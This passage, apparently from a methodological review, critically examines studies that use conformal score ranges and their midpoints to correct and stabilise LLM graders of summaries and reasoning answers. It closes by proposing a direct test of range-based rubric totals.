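Correcting single scores sometimes improves the ranking too. On a set of chatbot answers rated for helpfulness, the regression reduced Prometheus's squared error from 2.232 to 1.431 and raised its rank correlation from 0.152 to 0.244. The constant score would have had a squared error of about 1.56. Sahoo and colleagues also found that just 86 human ratings were enough for the method to beat the uncorrected grader on the summaries.

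Bias removal cannot explain the better ranking on coherence, because adding a constant to every score leaves the order unchanged, as does any straight-line correction that keeps higher scores higher. When DeepSeek's rank correlation for news summaries rose from 0.599 to 0.663, the network must have used information in the five probabilities that their mean does not capture. For example, probability split evenly between 2 and 4 has the same mean as probability concentrated on 3, but it may indicate a different kind of summary. The gain is real, but it comes from the network, and a number other than the midpoint, taken from the same output, might have shown it equally well.

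Sheng and colleagues did not test the obvious alternative to the midpoint, the mean of the network's own probabilities. Their claim that the midpoint is the minimum-variance estimate does not make up for this omission. A small variance is no advantage by itself, because a program that gives every answer a 3 has no variance. If the claim is about squared error, the 11 reasoning results in which the midpoint did worse than both alternatives they tested are further evidence against it. They are more cautious in a closing note on ethics, where they call the midpoint "a heuristic and convenient choice" and warn readers not to treat it as a mean or to assume that the uncertainty is symmetric.

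The network's training may not carry over to other material. When Sheng and colleagues fitted ranges to the news summaries and used them on the dialogue summaries, coverage for consistency fell to between 18% and 24%, depending on the grader. These ranges were only 0.5 to 0.6 points wide, which wrongly implied high certainty. The network had probably learned what ratings people usually give to news summaries, and the dialogue summaries received different ones. Coverage for coherence was higher, at 72% to 93%.

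### Two ratings of one summary

These experiments measure accuracy and provide little evidence on whether midpoints stay the same when grading is repeated. The best evidence is one example in which a model rated the same summary twice.

| | First rating | Second rating |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 5 | 4 |
| Mean of the score probabilities | 4.64 | 4.37 |
| Range | [4.612, 5] | [4.626, 5] |
| Midpoint | 4.806 | 4.813 |

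The scores differ by a full point, the means by 0.27 and the midpoints by less than 0.01. A developer would hope for this stability, but the researchers chose the example to illustrate that ranges can remain stable. The midpoints may also be stable because nearly all summaries get around 4.8, in which case ratings of different summaries would agree closely too. A useful test of repeat agreement would therefore compare the variation between runs with the variation between answers, as the intraclass correlation does.

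The average width of GPT-4o mini's ranges for coherence was also stable, staying between 2.97 and 3.03 points across five rewordings of the prompt. This does not show whether the range for any particular summary shifted.

### Showing the grader its range

A range could also help the grader reconsider its rating. Sheng and colleagues showed DeepSeek its first rating of each reasoning answer and the fitted range, told it that the expert's score had about a 90% chance of falling within that range, and asked for a final score. They used the best of the 30 sets of ranges for this test.

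The ratings barely changed. The squared error went from 2.204 to 2.194 on CosmosQA, from 1.371 to 1.381 on DROP, from 0.684 to 0.658 on e-SNLI and from 0.860 to 0.850 on GSM8K. When the first rating was inside the range, the model usually became more confident in it. For example, one answer that deserved a 3 had received a 4 and a range of [1,5]. The model kept the 4 because it fell "comfortably" within the range, although that range contains every possible score.

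When the first rating was outside the range, the model often kept it anyway. Limited to whole numbers, it left some summaries at 4 when the range was [4.67, 5], rejecting a move to 5 as too large. One reply wrongly placed 4 inside the range. When the researchers allowed fractions, the model often moved to the nearest bound, for example from 4 to 4.33 when the range was [4.33, 5]. That is only half the correction needed to reach the midpoint, about 4.67. For a developer who wants the midpoint as the final score, calculating it in a program is safer than giving the model the range and asking again.

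### Combining ranges from several graders

Liu extended the approach to several graders, using the same three models and the same datasets. A program takes the weighted average of the models' bounds, and a second conformal step then widens or narrows the resulting range. Liu used 40% of each dataset to fit the individual ranges, 10% for the second step and 50% for testing.

Each model's weight depends on how well it has agreed with the others in the past, which reduces the influence of a model that often gives odd ranges. But if two models make the same mistake and the third does not, the third would lose influence even though it was right.

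The results give little reason to prefer the combined ranges. The table compares them with the individual ranges in two cases, before rounding. The second case uses another of the nine fitting methods, one that tends to produce overly narrow ranges.

| Grader | News coherence: width and coverage | CosmosQA: width and coverage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2.62, 89.6% | 2.54, 73.1% |
| DeepSeek | 2.30, 90.1% | 2.66, 76.5% |
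| Qwen | 2.44, 89.5% | 2.44, 72.7% |
| Plain average of these three rows | 2.45, 89.8% | 2.55, 74.1% |
| Liu's combined range | 2.44, 89.8% | 2.54, 74.0% |

The combined ranges are about as wide as the average individual range and contain the reference score about as often. If the models' errors partly cancelled, combined ranges of that width should contain it more often. The 74.0% on CosmosQA, which Liu presents as an improvement on Qwen's 72.7%, is below the 76.5% that DeepSeek reached alone.

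The 74.0% is also hard to reconcile with the method. Liu gives a proof that the second conformal step should bring average coverage up to at least 90%, however poor the input ranges. The step uses only about 20 answers on the reasoning sets, so a single split could easily fall short, but an average over 30 splits should not be 16 points too low. The figures for the individual models are also identical to those of Sheng and colleagues, who used 50% of the data for fitting instead of 40%. Until someone repeats the experiment, its result is weak evidence that combining ranges helps.

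Liu reports only widths and coverage, so the study does not show whether the midpoint of a combined range is closer to the human rating than one model's midpoint or the average of three ordinary scores.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have asked a model for a range on each rubric item, added up the bounds, and compared the midpoint of the resulting range with an ordinary total. Related work does not test this either. *Beyond the Score*, for example, evaluates its sets of essay scores by their size and coverage, and leaves prompts that take the rubric into account for later work.

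The ranges in the studies by Sheng and colleagues and by Liu come from score probabilities and human ratings, while a stated range comes from the model alone, with nothing to correct a steady bias. If a grader rates fluency 1.7 points too low, it will probably set both bounds too low as well, so the large drops in squared error in these studies are not a reason to expect the same from stated ranges. Neither study adds up ratings. The four qualities of a summary could serve as a four-item rubric, but the researchers analysed each one separately, so the results do not show whether errors cancel or accumulate in a total.

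A first direct test would need no new human grading, because the news summaries already have human ratings on four qualities, for a total of up to 20 points. Grading 1,600 summaries on four items takes 6,400 requests, so five passes with single scores and five with ranges would take 64,000. The variation in each summary's total across the five passes would show whether midpoints are more repeatable, and comparing the totals with the human ones would show whether midpoints are more accurate. Researchers could then apply the same straight-line correction to both kinds of total to separate the effect of the ranges from the effect of removing bias.

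A fair test should also include the average of two ordinary scores per item and single scores from a grader told to choose the middle defensible score.

The news summaries would be an imperfect test, because people's ratings of fluency vary little and a scale of 1 to 5 has only 15 possible ranges, including those with equal bounds. Ranges could differ more from single scores on items worth 10 points, but a test with such items would probably require new human grades for every item.
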